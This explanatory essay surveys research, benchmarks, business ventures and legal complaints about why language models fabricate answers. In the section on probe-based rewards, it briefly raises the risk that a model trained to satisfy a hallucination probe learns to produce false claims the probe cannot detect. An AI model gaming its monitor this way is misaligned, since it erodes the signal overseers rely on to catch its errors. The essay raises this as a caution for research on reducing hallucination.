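Post-training can distort these signals. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences was poorly calibrated, although raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a similar effect on multiple-choice exam questions, where the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 percentage points after pretraining to 7.4 after post-training. At least when the possible answers are listed, a pretrained model can therefore estimate well how likely it is to be right, but express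 that estimate less accurately after post-training.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues' detector, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, does not need the model to state its confidence. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked where a little-known painter was born. Six answers mean Lyon, three mean Dijon and one means Nantes, but no two use the same words. A second model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The detector then calculates the entropy of the groups, where p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m:

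H = −Σ p(m) ln p(m)

For shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant Lyon, and 2.30 if each named a different town. If all ten were phrased differently, entropy calculated from the wording would be 2.30 in every case, so it would wrongly flag a model that knew the answer. The full version of the method also accounts for the probability the model gave to each answer.

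Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how often a detector gives a wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a right one, when one of each is picked at random. Guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, which means it ranked about one pair in five the wrong way round. Entropy based on wording averaged 0.69, and a version of Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false question averaged 0.70.

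Sampling ten answers also takes much more computation than producing one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training small classifiers, called probes, to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activity for a single answer. The probes worked fairly well even when they used only the activity from just before the model began to answer, so some of the uncertainty is present before decoding selects any words.

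### Known names and a default refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that produce this uncertainty. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active only occasionally. They gave Google's Gemma 2 models the names of athletes, films, cities and songs. Some features were active for names the models could recall facts about, and others for names they could not. The same features distinguished the two kinds of names in all four categories.

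The researchers then strengthened these features artificially. Strengthening a "known" feature made the model invent details about things it did not know, and strengthening an "unknown" feature made it refuse to answer about things it did know. The features were found in the pretrained model but also controlled refusals in the post-trained chat version, so post-training apparently taught the model to refuse using a signal that already existed. This fits Schulman's view that a pretrained model has some grasp of what it knows and that later training determines how it uses that information.

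Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that a related mechanism operates in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines to answer by default. When the model recognises a name, features for known entities suppress the features behind the refusal. It therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers suppressed the refusal themselves, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

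The mechanism can also go wrong without any interference. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model offered a famous 2012 paper on image recognition that other people wrote. Lindsey and colleagues think that recognising Karpathy's name switched off the model's refusal, even though it could not recall any of his papers. If models often recognise a name without knowing the fact requested, they should fabricate more about subjects they half know than about those they have never encountered. GPT-4o's answer about the Hackergame contest fits this pattern, since it identified the contest correctly but invented the challenges.

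This evidence comes from a few models and some favourable examples. Anthropic's method gave its researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probes trained to detect errors on one set of questions often failed on another, which suggests that models have different signals for different tasks rather than one general signal for truth. They also found cases in which a model kept giving a wrong answer even though its internal activity pointed to the right one.

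### Paying for detectors and probes

The idea that models have usable signs of their own ignorance has led to commercial products. Cleanlab, whose software found mistakes in datasets, raised $25 million in October 2023. Six months later it released a tool that scores how trustworthy a model's answer is, partly by asking the model to check itself and partly by comparing several answers. Because investors put in their money before the company shifted its focus from bad data to uncertainty, the funding is poor evidence that the uncertainty explanation attracted investment.

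Goodfire, which develops tools for understanding and changing the internal workings of models, is a better case. It raised $50 million in April 2025, with Anthropic among the investors, and another $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its announcement of the second round cited a method that had halved hallucinations in a language model, along with scientific uses such as finding signs of disease in models trained on biological data. Reducing fabrication was one argument for the investment, but probably not the main one, since investors had backed the company before this result.

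Meanwhile, probes had become more accurate. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model wrote. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the probes scored 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Goodfire went further and used probes for training. In its *Features as Rewards* (2026), probes pick out claims that Google's Gemma 3 12B has probably invented. The model learns to withdraw or correct these claims, and probes also supply the reward. The system was 58 per cent less likely to hallucinate than the original model and did about as well on standard tests. That figure overstates how much less the model invents in the first place, because the system also corrects claims after the model has made them.

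This is a clear example of an explanation steering research, because the method would make no sense to someone who thought models had no internal sign of their errors. The method is also risky, because a model rewarded for satisfying a probe could learn to produce false statements that the probe misses, which would damage the signal the method depends on.

### Rewarding an admission of ignorance

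Developers can also penalise false answers directly, without looking inside the model. The usual reinforcement learning for reasoning seems to make models less likely to decline questions they cannot answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that it could reduce a model's refusals by more than 80 per cent on mathematical problems that lacked the information needed for a solution. When such problems made up 10 per cent of the training examples, the models recovered much of their ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

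*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward to 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer. The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above average. Suppose a model makes four attempts, three of them false and the fourth "I don't know". Under binary grading all four score 0, so the model learns nothing. Under the new reward, the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely next time. *TruthRL* reduced hallucinations by 28.9 per cent across four sets of questions, compared with training on ordinary rewards.

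Goldberg warned in 2023 that rewarding a model for abstaining has no effect if it never abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) found this problem in two small models when they had to write their own answers. They abstained too rarely to learn from the reward, and training them first on examples of abstention only partly helped. On multiple-choice questions, a moderate reward reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy.

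Another approach lets the model answer but rewards it for stating an accurate level of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states. Suppose an answer has an 80 per cent chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.8, it earns 0.64 on average. If it claims to be certain, it earns 0.60. With a 30 per cent chance, the honest figure earns 0.09 and a claim of certainty loses 0.40.

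In general, a model that honestly states its confidence in an answer with probability p of being right earns p² on average. This is larger for likelier answers, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties for misplaced confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with a 50 per cent chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, so the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

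On questions that require combining several facts, the method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 37 percentage points to 3, while accuracy stayed about the same. This is better than most abstention training achieves, but the model still writes the doubtful answer, and a user or other software has to notice the low confidence score beside it.

Most of these experiments used models with a few billion parameters and questions whose answers software could check. They show that penalties can work, but not whether the leading laboratories use them. Companies rarely publish their reward schemes, so the best evidence about their models comes from outside tests.

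### How AA-Omniscience scores a guess

Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues used an AI agent to write its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in law, health, software, business and other fields. The agent also removed questions that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. Another model marks "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that it would need to check a source as not attempted.

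The models work without web search. Their instructions are to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, though the prompt does not turn this into a numerical threshold. The main measure is a net score:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A correct answer therefore earns one point, an incorrect one loses a point, and a partial answer or an abstention counts for nothing.

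Jackson and colleagues gave the incentive explanation as a reason for this scoring and cited Kalai and colleagues' preprint, which had appeared about ten weeks earlier. This is good evidence that the explanation influenced what they built. The formula builds on a suggestion in OpenAI's 2024 paper on SimpleQA, not on the incentive explanation.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Claude led with 4.8. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a program that abstained on every question would have come fourth. The questions are deliberately difficult, so the low scores do not mean assistants were usually wrong in everyday use.

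The separate hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as wrong answers divided by all answers, but reports an accuracy of 54 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Under that definition, correct and wrong answers would add up to more than 100 per cent of all answers, which is impossible. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* avoids this mistake when it reports a rate of 91 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

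### From GPT-5 to Gemini 4 Argon

The table shows how several leading models did on the original questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it. Claude Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is estimated from its accuracy and its net score of 43.

| Model | Tested | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong ÷ all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | November 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
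| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | By April 2026 | 55% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By September 2026 | 59% | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | About 73% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 50% | 15% | 8% |

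Models now answer considerably more questions correctly than they did when the benchmark launched, but their tendency to guess has not changed in step. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after the launch with a net score of 13, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its accuracy. Its successor from the same developer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was about as accurate but gave little more than half as many wrong answers, so a gain in knowledge can't explain the improvement.

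Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon had the lowest hallucination rate of any leading model. Its share of wrong answers was 15 percentage points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and its share of correct answers was 5 points lower. If both models had learned the same facts, Argon gave up one correct answer for every three wrong ones it avoided, but it may have learned fewer facts.

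Argon's net score was 42 and GPT-6 Astra's was 43, although Astra gave 13 percentage points more correct answers and about 11 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good, Argon is the better choice. A lawyer checking a citation might well want Argon, while someone looking for ideas to verify later might prefer Astra.

OpenAI's models have a reputation for guessing, but they differ in how often they do it. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy then recorded but guessed far more readily than its main rivals, including Claude Opus 4.7, whose hallucination rate was 36 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed even more readily. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) then reported that Astra's hallucination rate was 51 per cent,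 down from Sol's 92 per cent, and that its accuracy was four points higher. Astra still guesses often, but not often enough to be grouped with GPT-5.5.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the questions with version 1.1, a set of 3,000 that omits those that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4 per cent, followed by another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 11 per cent. Because the questions changed, Argon's fall from 15 to 4 per cent is not evidence that the model improved.

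Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, at 68 per cent. Its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent. Argon probably answered only 2 or 3 per cent of the questions wrongly, but its net score is not among the three highest, so it must have answered fewer than half correctly.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54. That score and its hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly. A model can therefore have broad knowledge and still rarely guess, although Fable 5.1 still scores higher than Carbon on knowledge.

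Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions, but there is little sign that developers have raised their scores by training on them. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Guessing as a training choice

Knowledgeable models differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that guessing depends partly on how developers train them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were two points apart on accuracy but 36 points apart on hallucination rate. Their hallucination rates should have been similar if missing knowledge forced a model to guess. Size alone also does not explain the differences. At launch, Jackson and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on the net score because it guessed less. Meta had trained the Llama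 3 models to decline questions they consistently got wrong. The result is consistent with that training having worked, but the models also differed in many other ways.

The results call for caution because the test's prompt asks models to abstain when unsure. A low rate therefore partly reflects how well a model follows that instruction, which users seldom include. A more knowledgeable model is also left with different unanswered questions, perhaps more of them on subjects it partly knows, where the known-name mechanism would be most likely to cause errors.

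A model that knows very little can also achieve a low rate by declining to answer. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate on the original questions, at 1 per cent. A model that small can hold few obscure facts, so it must have declined almost every question. Argon's result is more impressive because it combined restraint with an accuracy of 50 per cent.

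OpenAI's record shows that publishing a diagnosis does not by itself change a company's models. In September 2025, the company argued that tests reward guessing. Over the following year, the hallucination rates of its main models rose from 81 per cent for GPT-5 to 86 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Either OpenAI did not apply the diagnosis to these models or its attempts did not work on this kind of question.

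OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the rate on an internal hallucination test fell from 12.2 per cent for Sol to 4.2 per cent for Astra. It attributes the model as a whole to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and does not link the lower rate to a change in how the company scores answers. The improvement might be a late result of the diagnosis, but the public record does not establish this.

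Google does not appear to have explained publicly why Argon is the most cautious of the leading models. It may have rewarded abstention, used an internal signal or changed the examples in post-training, and the test results can't distinguish between these. Argon's caution is therefore not evidence that Google acted on any particular explanation of fabrication. It does show that a large laboratory was willing to release a flagship model with lower accuracy than its predecessor.

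Outside pressure to make that trade has grown. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15 per cent of the weight in the firm's main ranking of models, with 10 per cent for accuracy and 5 per cent for avoiding hallucination. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a headline score that penalises guessing.

The new weighting can slightly lower a model's score when the model gains knowledge, though, because its hallucination rate can rise. Take a model with 68 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, which are roughly Fable 5.1's figures. It earns 8.36 of the 15 available points. If it learns the answer to one question on which it used to abstain, its score falls to 8.35. If it replaces a wrong answer with an abstention, its score rises to 8.52.

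## Is fabrication built into the architecture?

Even Gemini 4 Argon, the most cautious of the leading models, gave wrong answers to about 8 per cent of the original AA-Omniscience questions. According to the architectural explanation, language models of the present design will always fabricate to some extent, however developers train or score them. Its supporters argue that no program can be right about everything, that small errors accumulate as a text gets longer, or that a model trained on text has no link to the world. These arguments often appear together, but they rest on different assumptions and support different remedies.

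### Can any program be right about everything?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) imagine a world in which every question has exactly one right answer, which a computer could work out. They define a model as any program that always gives an answer, and count it as hallucinating if, however many training examples it has seen, it gets at least one question wrong.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century. They list the models and the questions, then define the correct answers so that every model gets at least one wrong.

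| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | **No** |
| Right answer | No | No | Yes |

Each right answer is the opposite of the bold entry above it, so Model 1 is wrong about question 1, Model 2 about question 2, and so on. With more than two possible answers, a similar construction makes each model wrong about infinitely many questions. The list can contain just one model, so for any model there is some imaginary world that it gets wrong, whatever its architecture or training.

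The proof defines an imaginary world in which the right answers contradict the models' answers, so it doesn't show that the models must be wrong about the real world. A computer can work out the right answers in that imaginary world, so some other program would get all of them right. The theorem rules out a model that could learn the truth in every possible world, but an assistant only has to work in the real one.

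The theorem also doesn't account for how often people ask each question. An infinite number of errors can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only ten of the numbers from one to a billion are powers of ten. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that enough good training data can make errors very unlikely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That conclusion doesn't follow if "pervasive" means common in ordinary use.

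Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover hallucinations on problems within a model's computing ability. This excludes most familiar cases, since stating a birthday or naming a court case takes very little computation. The result is more relevant to tasks such as listing every 20-letter string from a two-letter alphabet, a list with more than a million entries. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives an even less typical example, in which a user asks a model for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate.

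The theorem applies to every computer program, so it gives no reason to prefer a new architecture. Xu and colleagues instead recommend outside aids such as databases, programmed restrictions and human control, because their main theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about the truth from sources other than training examples. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also cites the theorem as a reason to manage hallucination through retrieval and human oversight. Developers had been using retrieval since at least 2020, so the theorem gave them at most another reason to use it.

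### Do small errors accumulate?

Language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. In use, many of those earlier tokens come from the model itself and may be wrong. Researchers studied this problem, called exposure bias, well before ChatGPT. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces its formal treatment to a 2015 paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues, who proposed mixing a model's own predictions into its training. In 2020, Chaojun Wang and Rico Sennrich found that a training method that avoids exposure bias reduced hallucination in machine translation, which suggests that the bias was part of the cause.

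Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more sweeping argument. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error probability per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | Length at which the chance of being correct falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 tokens |
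| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 tokens |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 tokens |

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a slide on which LeCun stated his assumption that errors are independent and concluded, "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)." The Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces posts in which he accepted that training could reduce e, the probability of an error at each token, but thought a full solution would require fluent models that are not autoregressive.

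The arithmetic in LeCun's error-compounding argument is correct, but the argument may not describe real models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists its three assumptions: the error probability e is the same for every token, errors are independent, and a model can't recover from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) points out that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

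The first assumption is implausible because many tokens are easy to predict. Arbuzov and colleagues separate the k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical steps, from the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

In one study, about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. Suppose a 1,000-token answer has 90 such tokens, each with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and the other tokens are always right. The whole answer would be correct 40 per cent of the time, compared with 0.004 per cent if every token carried the same risk.

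If k stays at 9 per cent of the length, though, the probability still falls exponentially, but more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues get a milder decline by assuming that k grows more slowly than n, which they have not measured. Their assumption seems reasonable for a long argument that depends on a few decisions, but less so for a list of fifty biographies, where every sentence adds new facts. LeCun's formula may describe that kind of text fairly well.

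Dropping the assumption that errors are independent does not necessarily improve the outlook. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) considers a model whose earlier mistakes raise the chance of later ones. If the chance of error starts at 1 per cent and grows by 5 per cent at each step, it reaches about 2.5 per cent by the twentieth step. The paper offers this as a rough illustration and does not fit it to data.

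The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Suppose a model goes wrong with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, and when it is wrong has a 10 per cent chance at each step of noticing and correcting the mistake. In the long run, the chance that it is on the right track at any given step is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%

This figure does not fall as the answer gets longer. The text may contain false statements that the model later corrects, but reasoning models can make many of these corrections in a draft before answering the user. Miranda proposes testing whether a model of this kind fits real systems better than LeCun's formula, but reports no results.

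Arbuzov and colleagues cite a more direct reason to doubt the formula. Having a model solve each problem several times and give its most common answer raised accuracy on a test of school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points without retraining. This works because different attempts go wrong in different places. It helps much less when the model lacks a fact, since the attempts may all fail in the same way.

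Accumulation also explains short fabrications poorly. On SimpleQA, where a typical answer is a name or a date, o4-mini got only about a fifth of the questions right. To produce that result for a five-token answer, LeCun's formula would need an error probability of about 27 per cent per token. Assuming an error rate that high is just another way of saying that the model doesn't have the facts.

Some errors seem to come from the transformer design. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes mistakes on repetitive tasks, including arithmetic, to imprecision in attention, the mechanism that picks out relevant earlier tokens. Its formula for the error rate matched measurements in several cases, even when the prompt explained how to solve the task. This is evidence of an architectural weakness in handling prompts with many similar tokens, but it doesn't explain why a model would invent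 someone's birthday.

The accumulation argument still influences research. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) justifies a new method, "erasable" reinforcement learning, by arguing that a model cannot undo an early error on its own. The paper accepts much of LeCun's diagnosis but proposes training autoregressive models differently instead of replacing them.

### Does a model need a link to the world?

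In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reply to OpenAI's argument that tests reward guessing. They argue that transformers learn which tokens go together and do not represent the world. Where the training text is sparse or contradictory, a transformer fills the gap with a plausible continuation, which they say no change in incentives can prevent.

Their evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks a model's claims against a structured database of facts and withholds those it cannot validate. They report perfect abstention precision in every subject they tested, and conclude that only external checking and abstention can eliminate hallucination.

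Precision normally means that whenever the system abstained, it was right to do so. A system could meet that standard by abstaining once, correctly, and fabricating every other answer, so the figure should be reported with the number of false answers the system gave and the number of questions it left unanswered. The task is also much easier when the database contains the facts being tested. The experiment supports the claim that an external check can stop fabrication on questions the database covers, but it can't show that nothing else would work.

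Other evidence counts against the claim that incentives and training make no difference. When Gekhman and colleagues taught a model to say "I don't know" to questions it could not answer, its wrong answers fell by about two-thirds, though its architecture had not changed. Researchers have also found features inside transformers that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that these methods reduce fabrication without eliminating it. That is true so far, but it is a much weaker claim than saying that the architecture accounts for the fabrication rates of current models.

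Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim that fabrication is inevitable by describing a simple program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions it can look up or calculate, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. If the database is correct, the program never fabricates. They conclude that fabrication is inevitable only for pretrained models that are well calibrated in the sense their theorem uses.

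This is compatible with Xu and colleagues' result because the two papers use different standards. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers will never hallucinate. But once it answers a question outside its training data, they can imagine a world in which the answer is false. The calculator would fail that standard too, since they could imagine a world where 3 plus 8 makes 12, but that is no reason to distrust its arithmetic in the real world.

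The simple program is also nearly useless as an assistant. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones. Their example shows that a program can avoid fabrication by doing less, but not how much a broadly useful assistant would have to give up.

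Their analysis also weakens the case for abandoning next-word prediction. They prove a lower bound on errors for any model fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it writes one word at a time, and note that people also speak one word at a time. A non-autoregressive model with the same training goal would have the same problem with birthdays missing from its training data.

### A billion dollars for world models

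LeCun described his alternative in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). A network would give each possible answer a score, called its energy, that is near zero if the answer suits the question and higher if it does not. The system would start with an abstract representation of an answer and adjust it step by step to lower the energy. A simpler component would then turn the result into words. LeCun thought this would let a system use more computation on harder questions.

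The design still depends on how well the network scores answers. If the network assigns a false birthday as low an energy as the true one, the search can return the false date. Developers would then still need to supply the fact or train the system to abstain.

LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, which develops world models. World models predict how a situation will change, including in response to an action, often from video or other sensor data. In March 2026, the company, then less than three months old, raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

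People outside the company had connected LeCun's ideas with fabrication. In a Hacker News discussion, vessenes, in *Ask HN*, summarised his view as a belief that language models "will never fix hallucinations" because of runaway errors. The investors gave other reasons:

- Cathay Innovation's *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) is Enabling the Next AI Revolution* (2026) cites years of work with AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, and hopes for "systems that reason about cause and effect".
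- Hiro Capital (2026) praises the team and the prospect of building world models in Europe. LeCun sits on the firm's advisory board.
- SBVA (2026), which invested €30 million, emphasises manufacturing and robotics.
- HV Capital's *World Models* comes closest to the architectural explanation. It describes language models as having never experienced the real world, and AMI as a bet that this is "a fundamental limitation, not a temporary one".

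In its mission statement, AMI Labs promises reliable and controllable systems but does not mention hallucination. Nabla (2025), which makes an AI assistant for doctors, listed hallucinations among the "structural constraints" of language models when it announced its partnership with AMI Labs. Nabla had its own interests in the matter, since LeBrun had been its chief executive and LeCun was an investor.

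On the first test of steering, then, the investors stated a belief about the limits of language models but hardly any about fabrication. LeCun was also working on the remedy before his formula became well known. Miranda cites a tutorial on energy-based learning that LeCun co-wrote in 2006, and in LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun recalls working on video prediction for at least a decade before prediction succeeded with text. Investors would have a reason to fund world models for robots and factories even if chatbots never fabricated.

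LeCun's own emphasis has also changed. In the conversation with Manyika, he lists three limitations: noisy physical data is hard to predict, language models lack a world model for planning, and no model can be trained on every question people might ask. He does not list accumulating errors. Dina (2026) similarly reports, in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, that LeCun's main objection is that language models will not lead to real intelligence. This broader architectural explanation probably influenced the investment, but there is little evidence that a wish to stop fabrication did.

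### Checking every step

Other companies keep the language model and check its output. One is Harmonic, founded in 2023 by Tudor Achim and Robinhood chief executive Vlad Tenev. Its system, Aristotle, writes mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. Achim has said the company can guarantee answers without hallucinations in the quantitative subjects Aristotle covers. By November 2025, investors valued Harmonic at $1.45 billion.

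If a checker rejects each wrong step in a proof and the model tries again, errors add computing time but don't remain in the proof. Suppose a proof needs 10,000 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. Without a checker, its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. With a checker, the model needs about two attempts per step, or 20,000 in all.

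One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By LeCun's formula, a system would need an error rate of about one in 25 million lines to have a 50 per cent chance of getting all of them right.

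The proof refutes the idea that a very long output from a language model is bound to be wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a checker verified every step and Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof doesn't show that Claude could have written 17 million correct lines without help. The proof's length is also a poor guide to its difficulty, since a version of only 76,000 lines appeared five days later. Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version with computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result supports Miranda's suggestion that the important difference may be whether a model has a checker, not whether it is autoregressive or follows LeCun's alternative.

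It also partly supports Ackermann and Emanuilov, who want something outside the model to decide what counts as true. But Lean checks only whether a conclusion follows from definitions and axioms. People must still check that the formal statement means what they intended, and no similar program can check an arbitrary claim about a person's birthday.

Amazon sells a version of this idea for business rules. It introduced Automated Reasoning checks for its Bedrock service in December 2024 and made them generally available in August 2025. Suppose a company allows parental leave only after 12 months of employment, and its chatbot tells an employee of eight months that they qualify. The service translates the policy into logical rules and the chatbot's answer into logical statements, then uses a solver to find the contradiction.

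The result can be wrong even when the solver's logic is correct, because software first has to translate the policy and the answer from ordinary language into logic, and it may mistranslate either. The service also can't detect an outdated policy or check a claim that the rules don't cover.

Harmonic and Amazon both present checking as a remedy for hallucination, so they meet the first test of steering better than AMI's investors do. But the techniques are older than the problem. Lean dates from 2013, and Amazon had used automated reasoning for years to check security settings in its cloud. Harmonic's investors also had reason to fund a system that could prove new theorems, whether or not ordinary chatbots fabricate. Amazon's product is better evidence of steering, because checking a chatbot's answers against written rules has little purpose except to catch false ones. It supports only the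 modest explanation that a model's probabilities don't guarantee truth, which a customer could accept without thinking that language models need a new architecture.

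## What did regulators, courts and complainants ask for, and on which explanation?

Regulators and courts have to decide who is responsible for a model's false statement, so they need some idea of what caused it. A regulator who thinks the model holds a false record can order its owner to correct it. A judge who thinks errors are unavoidable will expect users to check the output. Someone who thinks the company could have prevented the error will want it to pay compensation, or at least to test its product. Few of these people give a technical explanation, so the remedy is often the best evidence of the cause they had in mind.

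### Correcting a false record

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people have errors corrected or erased. The Austrian privacy group noyb has twice filed complaints against OpenAI under it.

The first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. The company said it could block the date only by blocking everything ChatGPT produced about him. In the complaint, noyb asked the Austrian regulator to investigate the accuracy of ChatGPT's personal data, make OpenAI comply with the law and impose a fine.

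The second complaint came from Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. It got his home town and number of sons right. In March 2025, noyb (2025) asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the answer and "fine-tune" its model to produce accurate results about him.

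These remedies fit badly with noyb's own explanation of the cause. In both cases the group described ChatGPT as a program that predicts likely words, and in the second it quoted OpenAI's warning about "the probabilistic nature of machine learning". If that explanation is right, there may be no false record to correct. The group cited no web page that called Holmen a murderer. Deleting the saved conversation would remove one copy of the story without changing the model.

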